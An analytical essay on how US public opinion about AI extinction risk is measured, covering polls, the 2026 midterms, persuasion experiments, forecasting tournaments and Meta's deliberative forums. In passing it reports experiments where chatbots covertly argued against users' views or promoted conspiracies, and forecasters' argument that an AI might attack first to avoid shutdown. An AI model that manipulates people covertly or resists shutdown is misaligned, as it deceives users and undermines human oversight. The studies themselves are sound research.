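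These opinions were already public. Axios points out that Geoffrey Hinton had estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, and that Musk had put the risk as high as 20 percent. This time more people heard them, so the episode is close to a natural experiment on how sensitive public opinion is to news. However, a post's view count is not the number of Americans who saw it, since one user can generate several views and many users live outside the United States.

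Several polls found widespread worry just after the event. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But a single poll taken after the event can't show that it increased worry, because the same people may have been just as worried in August. This also applies to Quinnipiac's 73 percent. The useful evidence comes from polls that asked identical questions before and after the event.

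The Quinnipiac University Poll had one such question, on whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53 percent expected more harm, which Quinnipiac described as little changed from March. Weeks of alarming headlines had not noticeably changed people's general judgement of AI's effect on daily life. This doesn't show whether fear of extinction grew, because a person can become more afraid that AI will kill everyone and still expect it to help with their homework or job.

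YouGov's polls suggest more movement. YouGov described American concerns as "rising quickly" in its article on the 18–21 September survey. In Britain, its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported growing worry after a week of warnings. YouGov published its figures on liberals and conservatives in the same month, so part of the 19-point rise among liberals could be a reaction to the news. But the earlier figure for liberals dates from 2023, so we can't be certain that the warnings caused the whole rise. Concern in the country as a whole had already grown nine points between late 2024 and April 2026, long before Coxon resigned.

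Nonresponse bias may also explain part of any rise in concern. After alarming news, people who are frightened of AI may be more willing to complete a survey about it, so measured concern could rise even if nobody had changed their mind. Surveying the same people before and after the news would reduce this problem, provided the less interested ones did not drop out.

On Zaller's account, some of the alarm should fade as the news moves on. Concern fell after an earlier peak in 2023, when YouGov recorded its highest national figure, 46 percent, just after technology leaders had signed the open letter calling for a pause. The figure was 43 percent seven months later and 36 percent by the end of 2024. To check whether the concern in a September 2026 poll lasted, readers can look for a poll that asked the same question the following winter or later. If concern among liberals is still near 61 percent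 by then, the warnings are unlikely to be the only reason for it.

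## Check how much the concern matters to people

A sincere and lasting worry can still have almost no effect on politics. Politicians pay most attention to opinions that might lose them votes, and a voter usually has to judge two candidates on dozens of issues at once. Someone who fears extinction from AI but votes based on food prices gives neither candidate a reason to act on that fear.

### Voters who expect extinction but rank other issues higher

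In the poll for The Argument, the same 3,008 registered voters answered questions about the danger and about their priorities, which allows an unusual check. Jain reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and 6 percent listed AI among their top two issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these three.

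| | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction by AI is likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Do not | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7 percent of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI as a top issue (2/27), compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else (4/73). If the two answers were unrelated, 1.6 percent of voters would have given both (0.27 × 0.06), which is close to the actual 2 percent. Because the published figures are rounded, the 7 percent could be anywhere from 4 to 11 percent. Even 11 percent would be surprisingly low for people who think extinction is likely.

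The Argument's headline went too far in saying that these 25 percent "don't care", because a voter who cares about prices, health care and AI has to leave one of them out of a top two. But expecting extinction seems to have made people hardly any more likely to put AI first.

### Why the belief has so little effect on priorities

One explanation is that other problems are more pressing. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters in the November 2026 midterm elections called the economy the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, which left roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined. But high prices affect everyone, so they can explain why few voters rank AI first, but not why people who expect extinction rank it hardly more often than people who don't. Few people would put prices first if they expected to die soon, so most of the 27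 percent must see extinction as less certain, more remote or harder to prevent than the word "likely" suggests.

Some of the 27 percent may not really believe their answer. The Yahoo/YouGov poll suggested that part of the public agrees with almost any prediction a pollster reads out. But shallow answers would have to make up nearly all of the 27 percent to explain the result on their own. Even if half of these voters had no real belief and ranked AI as a top issue as often as everyone else, only about 9 percent of the sincere half would have ranked it as a top issue.

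A small study gives mixed evidence on how deep such worries go. In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate 16 possible problems with AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned") (Travis M., *What concerns people about AI?*). People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. Some people who call extinction likely may therefore be expressing a general unease about AI. But half of the participants read longer descriptions with frightening examples, and their average concern was only 0.14 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. If people had been making up their answers on the spot, the examples should have had a larger effect.

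The danger may also feel distant. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that it stays theoretical as long as voters don't see AI's effects in their own lives. For example, they said voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are the most exposed to AI. Similarly, the Clearer Thinking study found that 55 percent of people were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, compared with 35 percent for its effects on their own lives. Forty-three percent worried more about society than about themselves, and only 2.4 percent worried more about themselves.

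The same happens with jobs. In an August 2025 survey of 1,128 adult US citizens, YouGov found that 62 percent expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but only 22 percent of workers were worried about their own current job. Many workers could be right that their own jobs are safe, but nobody would be safe from extinction. People who think extinction is likely but feel no personal threat are therefore probably picturing it far in the future, or have not applied the idea to themselves.

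If distance is the main reason, a disaster could quickly make AI a major voting issue. Jain compared AI to abortion. Polls showed that most Americans didn't want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, but they didn't show how badly Republicans would suffer politically when the court did so in 2022. For extinction risk, the warning would have to come from a smaller disaster that people survived.

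Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suggest that people also avoid the subject because it reminds them of death. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI. Their own results don't fit the explanation well. In their comparison of campaign messages about AI, messages about weapons of mass destruction and about children did better than messages about extinction. But weapons of mass destruction also involve death, and focus group participants who discussed children repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

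Finally, people may feel powerless. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and on focus groups in which people described technological change as something that happens to them. A voter who thinks nobody can stop AI has good reason to vote on other issues, no matter how much AI frightens them. Feeling powerless could explain The Argument's result even if most of the 27 percent meant what they said.

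A pollster could distinguish between these explanations by also asking people who call extinction likely how sure they are, when they expect it, and whether they think a government could prevent it.

### Where extinction ranks among threats and among worries about AI

In its August 2025 survey, YouGov also asked people to choose up to three threats from a list as the most likely causes of human extinction.

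| Cause | All | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 61% | 56% | 56% | 55% |
| Climate change | 34% | 49% | 26% | 56% | 12% |
| Pandemic | 26% | 20% | 31% | 35% | 19% |
| Meteor or asteroid | 22% | 13% | 24% | 19% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 16% | 21% | 11% | 12% | 18% |
| Volcano or tsunami | 15% | 13% | 19% | 14% | 17% |

AI ranked fifth, as it did for concern among the nine threats in YouGov's 2023 poll. The 16 percent for AI was well above the 9 percent in the British open question, which offered no list.

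The limit of three choices explains little of AI's low rank. The 90 percent who didn't answer "don't know" picked about 2.3 causes on average, so at least a third of them left a choice unused. Many people could have added AI without dropping another cause but didn't.

Young adults chose AI almost twice as often as people aged 65 and over, a gap too large to be due to chance. The 6-point gap between Republicans and Democrats is within the margin of error for groups of this size. Republicans may also have had more choices left for AI, because so few of them chose climate change.

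Very advanced AI also ranks low among people's worries about AI itself. In the Clearer Thinking study, superintelligence came 13th of the 16 problems. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, followed by job losses. Weaponised drones came sixth and the gradual handover of control to AI seventh. Only low-quality AI content, relationships with AI and the suffering of AI systems ranked below superintelligence.

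The exact rank of superintelligence is uncertain, because many of the averages were too close together to distinguish with a sample of 403 people. But the gap between it and the top three is reliable, according to Travis M. Despite its low rank, superintelligence had an average rating above 2, or "somewhat concerned", as did every other problem except AI suffering.

The study is an imperfect measure of people's fear of extinction, because half of the participants never saw the longer definition of superintelligence, the only one that mentioned the end of all life on earth. The short definition described an AI that might shape civilisation "in ways harmful to humanity".

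### Which messages people say would move them

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which arguments about AI might get people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans recruited from online panels. The survey used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk (which includes extinction), inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction.

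They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times on average (15 × 4 / 18 = 3.3). A message scored zero if people picked it as most and least compelling equally often, and above zero if they picked it as most compelling more often.

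Of the six themes, jobs and children scored highest and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's summary overstates the result by calling it the weakest theme "across all demographics".

"Mobilising" here refers to people's own predictions about which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers didn't observe whether anyone did. Jobs, the winning theme, might mobilise fewer people than these predictions suggest. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

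MaxDiff scores are also relative. Even if all 18 messages would have persuaded people to sign a petition, one theme would still have come last. The test supports the claim that messages about jobs appeal to more people than messages about extinction, but not the paper's stronger claim that extinction messages are "ineffective". Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One odd message about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health theme, which would otherwise have scored about zero. A badly written message could have lowered the existential risk score too.

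The researchers come from the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They were not trying to play down the danger of extinction, since they want public pressure for rules that would reduce it as well as everyday harms. Their strategy is to campaign on jobs and children, then steer the resulting anger towards broad measures such as safety tests before companies release new models. They present the message test as validating that strategy, so they had some interest in finding that messages about extinction did badly. They ran the test almost a year before the warnings of September 2026.

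### The 2026 midterm elections

Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, about six weeks after those warnings. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as "a newly prominent issue". It reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, but it does not list extinction as a campaign issue.

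In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article for the AI policy publication Transformer, Hashim (2026) wrote that this was not "the AI election". AI did not seem to have decided votes, he wrote, except in some local races and ballot measures. This is compatible with WilmerHale's account, which described what candidates talked about rather than what decided votes.

Polls seem to differ widely on how much AI affected people's votes. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) reports that 56 percent of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as saying that AI came last in his post-election poll, at 1 percent of what drove people's votes.

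The most likely reason is the type of question. Voters can call many things a major factor when a pollster asks about each one separately, but far fewer will pick AI from a list of competing issues. NBC also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for local reasons. If Cygnal's figure is roughly right, at most about 1 percent of Americans voted mainly out of fear of extinction, because the figure covers every worry about AI. The other 99 percent weren't necessarily content with AI, since Cygnal's respondents also put AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies.

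Mills reports that opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these votes. Data centres were probably already controversial in the places that held votes, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities.

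These results suggest that voters who feel powerless about AI in general will still act when they can vote to stop something specific. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters were angry that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". But voters' stated objections to data centres were mostly about electricity, water and the environment, and no ballot measure included a policy on extinction.

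Candidates' victories are weaker evidence. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor on an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor had run advertisements against technology companies or data centres. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the party's success partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. However, Hashim says the result was, by some measures, the Democrats' best since the Watergate scandal of the 1970s, so many of these candidates might have won anyway.

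The same caution applies to campaign money. Two groups critical of the AI industry targeted 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. But according to Gage, groups that favour AI safety or oppose the power of technology companies outspent the industry's allies by $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

Efforts to reduce extinction risk may still benefit from the attention that other worries have brought to AI. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, and Hashim thinks a law requiring tests and approval of the most powerful models could pass within months. That would resemble the strategy of Trippenbach and colleagues, in which anger about everyday harms leads to rules that also cover catastrophes. They warned that this strategy could instead produce only narrow fixes, such as age limits on chatbots, which would do nothing to prevent extinction.

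## See how people respond to the arguments for and against

Most people who answer polls about AI extinction risk have probably never heard the full case for or against it. Their concern would be better informed if they still held it after hearing both sides. Researchers can test this by presenting the arguments and measuring how people's views change, ideally against a control group.

### A talk at Harvard

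On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

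*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares attendees' estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. This outcome is broader than extinction, and that condition probably raised the estimates. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

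| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, as one would expect if the others had already heard the arguments. However, Kestin and Soares asked about earlier familiarity only after the event, and people who had just changed their minds might have decided that they hadn't known much beforehand. This could explain part of the pattern. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

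Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same statement. People who attend an event about a book with that title may also be more willing than others to accept its argument.

Another kind of self-selection happened during the evening. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 did not complete the second. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the result exaggerates the effect. Supposing that none of the 40 had changed their estimates, the average rise would have been:

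(89 × 6.4)/129 = 4.4 points

The event also presented one side more fully. Kestin raised objections, such as that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. But the only invited speaker was Soares, who is also an author of the study. A talk by a sceptic might have moved the same people in the opposite direction.

The survey had no control group. Random wavering can't explain the result, because it would have produced about as many falls as rises. But some attendees may have raised their estimates to please the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. If the organisers had randomly sent half the audience to hear a sceptic instead, they could have compared the effects of the two cases. They also didn't ask again weeks later, so the change may have faded.

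A pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, has similar weaknesses. Participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks, and 79 percent then said they were more concerned. This shows that a short, one-sided presentation can make people report more concern, but not how they would respond to a balanced one.

### Headlines and short arguments

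Randomised experiments avoid several of these problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons from Prolific. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same for all three topics.

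The existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are small. People rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so they may have been rating what AI could do rather than what they expected it to do.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the common criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation and biased decisions. They found no consistent evidence of such distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment.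 Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

Oddly, they rated the impact of existential risks, if these happened, about equal to that of immediate harms. Some may not have pictured everyone dying, or the rating scale may not have let them say that extinction would be far worse. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that institutions could still be distracted. A government might move money from one problem to the other even if voters worry about both.

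A small survey described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* included arguments against extinction risk, which Hoes and Gilardi didn't show to anyone. Over four rounds, about 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Each then read one of eleven arguments and gave a second estimate.

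In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments below each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If people had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split this lopsided would happen about one time in 80. In the main round, which had 500 participants and no counterarguments, 20 percent raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 points.

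Counterarguments therefore seem to have reversed the direction of change. But AI Impacts compared separate rounds rather than randomly assigning people to see counterarguments, and it called the survey "small and scrappy". A commenter suggested following each counterargument with a response, which might reverse the direction again, since whichever side speaks last may have an advantage.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy that said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling argument that AI might threaten humanity. It was among the worst at raising estimates of the risk, but its overall results were similar to those of the real arguments. Some respondents were evidently not weighing what they read, so small average changes in such surveys may be weak evidence of an argument's quality.

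The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising participants' estimates of extinction risk. Its example of a probability that experts assign to extinction was 5 percent. Participants had begun with an average estimate of 24 percent and a median of 11 percent, so many may have lowered their estimates towards that figure. Campaigners who quote expert probabilities to alarm the public could reassure some people instead.

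Experts' views may be harder to change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Each person rated nine statements about AI safety before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts: an explanation by the AI researcher Stuart Russell of why AI might pursue the wrong goals, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy about several technologies, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk.

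Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. With two groups that small, the difference in ratings has a margin of error of about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. That is more than twice the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, so the experiment could easily have missed a similar effect.

Field also found that experts who knew more about AI safety research were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. He suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to study it, and his reading experiment gives his explanation little support.

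### Months of argument among forecasters

A headline or a short text may give people too little information. From June to October 2022, 169 people exchanged arguments about extinction in a tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics up to a few years ahead. The other 89 were experts in AI, nuclear weapons and other risks. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasoning, and could win prizes for persuading others.

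Rose Hadshar and the institute summarised the results for AI. The tournament counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction.

| Median forecast by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10 percent of humans within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Forecasters who gave low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. They also expected humans to defend themselves and to be reluctant to give AI control of critical systems. Those who gave high estimates replied that companies would hand over control because it was efficient, that an AI might attack first to avoid being shut down, and that it might need to succeed only once. Some thought an AI could make the Earth uninhabitable by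 accident while pursuing another goal.

After months of this, few people had changed their minds, and the AI experts' median for extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Different views about how soon powerful AI would arrive don't fully explain the gap. In a later survey, the institute asked some participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could replace all human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. The superforecasters' median then rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent, which left the experts six times higher.

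The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how it brought together 22 forecasters and experts, some concerned and some sceptical. Many of their disagreements rested on differences in worldview that go beyond AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next thousand years, so people who appear to disagree about whether AI is dangerous may partly disagree about when it would become so.

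The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's short-term predictions with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to be settled. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent.

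This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' low figure, since they seem to have expected slower progress than occurred. But it doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate individuals were about as worried about extinction as the rest.

The tournament therefore gives little reason to expect a better-informed public to agree on how likely extinction is. If well-informed people who were paid to persuade each other stayed so far apart, ordinary people who still disagree after studying the subject have not necessarily misunderstood it.

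### Whether extinction probabilities should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write about the limits of AI, go further and argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should give these numbers no weight. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident by counting past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids using physics and records of small impacts, but no comparable theory predicts how AI will develop or whether people will control it.

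That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero, at least 100 times lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't settle who is right, because it shows almost nothing about skill at judging rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a figure below 1 percent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse.

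Their argument is political as well as statistical. They believe a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that governments should not use these estimates to justify restricting AI development, and should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

One reader replied below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, but this is a principle about liberty, not evidence about the danger. Someone who thinks the makers of a hazardous product should first show that it is safe would put the burden on the AI companies.

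The tournament also suggests that people can agree on some policies without agreeing on a probability. Hadshar reports that when participants divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought extinction from AI very unlikely, perhaps because other risks already received more money. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing can be done without a reliable probability, but it doesn't justify costly measures such as halting AI development, for which the difference between 0.4 and 3 percent could matter a lot.

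The criticism applies even more strongly to probability estimates from the general public. In one survey, the public's median estimate fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million when the format changed. The criticism is less damaging to polls about concern, because a person can have good reasons to worry about a danger that nobody can quantify.

### Being informed and being persuaded

Someone who changes their mind after hearing an argument may not be better informed. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A before-and-after survey can't distinguish the two, since both may produce the same change. Recent experiments with chatbots help us interpret such changes, although none was about extinction.

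In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

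The researchers conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably exaggerate how much chatbots sway people in daily life, where people don't have to listen. The same reasoning applies to the Harvard talk, whose audience sat through an hour of discussion about extinction. Most voters will encounter the topic briefly, if at all, and can change the subject. A large shift in opinion after a single event is therefore weak evidence that national opinion would move as far if the arguments became better known.

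However, giving people information can also persuade them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters. Its advantage seems to have come from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

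But the information need not be true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief, and people rated the ones promoting the conspiracy as more informative. Chatbots told to use only accurate information were much worse at promoting conspiracies. Accuracy does seem to limit what a persuader can achieve, but listeners can't reliably tell when information is inaccurate.

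This matters for the Harvard study, in which people also became more confident in their estimates, especially newcomers. Kestin and Soares treat the link between changed estimates and higher confidence as evidence that people truly updated their beliefs. They may be right, but people can feel better informed without having learned much. A short test on the main arguments on both sides, given before and after the talk, would have been stronger evidence of learning.

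Another approach is to compare a change in opinion with the change that deliberation produces. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) asked 4,088 Americans for their views on policy proposals before and after a conversation with one of six chatbots. Three-quarters were assigned to discuss the proposals, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls, so the study could check whether the chatbots moved opinion in the same direction as deliberation had.

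Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations, which lasted about ten minutes on average. The control group showed no such pattern, so the content of the discussion seems to have caused these shifts. A short conversation may reproduce some of the effect of a deliberative poll.

The chatbot conversations didn't narrow the average gap between Democrats and Republicans, though, while the deliberative polls narrowed it by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, whereas other participants in a deliberative poll often disagree with them. About half of the proposals concerned AI, but those dealt with matters such as whether chatbots should cite their sources or give offensive answers, not with extinction.

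## Compare with deliberative polls

A deliberative poll gives people a weekend with the arguments on both sides, while a headline or short talk gives them a few minutes of argument, usually from one side. The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, led by James Fishkin, has run several such polls on AI. Participants were usually more positive about AI afterward than before.

The best documented is a forum that the lab ran for Meta in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes four parallel polls in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with 1,545 participants and a control group of 1,108. The participants discussed how AI chatbots should behave, such as whether they should seem human or remember past conversations. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent in the United States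 and from 65.8 to 74.6 percent in Spain.

An AI company could cite these figures as evidence that people worry about AI because they don't understand it. To judge that claim, readers need to know how the organisers chose the participants, what the participants discussed, and how much the control group's views changed without discussion.

### How 16,344 people became 1,545

YouGov interviewed 16,344 adults from its opt-in panels and asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. A third said yes, and the organisers randomly divided them into a group they would invite and a control group that would only fill in the two questionnaires.

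| Stage | Invited to deliberate | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 16,344 in total | |
| Interested in taking part | 5,476 in total | |
| Assigned | 3,974 | 1,502 |
| Completed | 1,545 (39%) | 1,108 (74%) |

Fewer than one in ten of the people interviewed took part, and those who did may have been more interested in AI than the rest. YouGov weighted the results for factors such as age, gender and education, but not for interest in AI. Before the event, 59.5 percent of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. In the national sample that Pauketat and colleagues surveyed a year later, only 29 percent had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI. The questions differ, but the gap suggests that the forum attracted people who already liked trying new technology. The control group can't reveal this bias, because its members had also said they were interested.

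The second is willingness to give up a weekend. About 61 percent of the people invited dropped out, compared with 26 percent of the controls, who only had to answer another questionnaire. Random assignment makes two groups similar at the start, but they can become different if different kinds of people drop out of each.

Chang and colleagues checked for this by comparing the two groups' first answers on 36 proposals. Chance alone should produce a significant difference on about two of them. The groups differed significantly on one proposal in the United States, two in Spain, three in Brazil and 13 in Germany. On a scale from 0 to 10, German participants gave an average rating of 3.8 to letting informed users treat chatbots however they like, including as romantic partners, while German controls gave it 4.8. The German participants were more cautious from the start on some questions, which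 makes the German results less reliable than the others.

### What happened during the weekend

Participants filled in the first questionnaire before they saw any briefing materials. A questionnaire alone can change opinions, because it may prompt people to think or read about the subject. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the forum's data and found that members of the control group disagreed with one another slightly less the second time they answered on 43 of 44 questions, although they had not taken part in any discussion. Without a control group, the organisers might have attributed convergence of this kind to deliberation.

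The briefing materials then set out 38 proposals with arguments for and against each, and an advisory committee checked the materials for the organisers. But even if each proposal was described fairly, the choice of proposals was narrow. Everything on the agenda concerned the behaviour of chatbots, and no topic covered whether companies should build more powerful AI at all. A participant who feared extinction would have had little chance to discuss it.

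A briefing on extinction would be much harder to balance. Organisers would have to decide, for example, whether to give the superforecasters' low estimates as much space as the AI experts' higher ones. People on each side might reasonably object to equal space, since they disagree about which forecasters have the relevant expertise.

Participants next met by video in groups of about ten. Software moderated the discussions by managing a queue of speakers, encouraging quiet people to talk, intervening when anyone was rude and moving the group from one proposal to the next. Goyal and colleagues report a limit of 45 seconds per turn, which stops confident people from talking at length. Some participants may still distrust the software. After a later Meta forum, 20 percent of participants agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions, according to Stanford Deliberative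 Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on AI Wearables* (2026).

Discussion can also push like-minded people towards more extreme views. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers, which found that deliberation increased polarisation about as often as it reduced it. The organisers lowered this risk by assigning people to groups at random, so few groups would contain only enthusiasts or only sceptics.

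Each group also wrote questions for panels of competing experts, who answered them in sessions for everyone. The advisory committee supplied many of these experts, so its members influenced both the written and spoken arguments. An unusually persuasive expert affects everyone in the same direction, while a persuasive speaker in a small group affects only about ten people, and these smaller effects may cancel out across groups.

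Participants completed the second questionnaire after the last expert session, so the two questionnaires can't show whether any change lasted for months. Their later answers may also reflect short-lived goodwill towards AI after an enjoyable weekend of discussing it. In all four countries, participants rated the small-group discussions above 8 out of 10.

### What remains after subtracting the control group

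The control group allows a calculation called difference-in-differences, which removes changes that would have happened without the event:

(participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service, even without telling them. Support fell among participants in every country, but it also fell among the controls in three of them.

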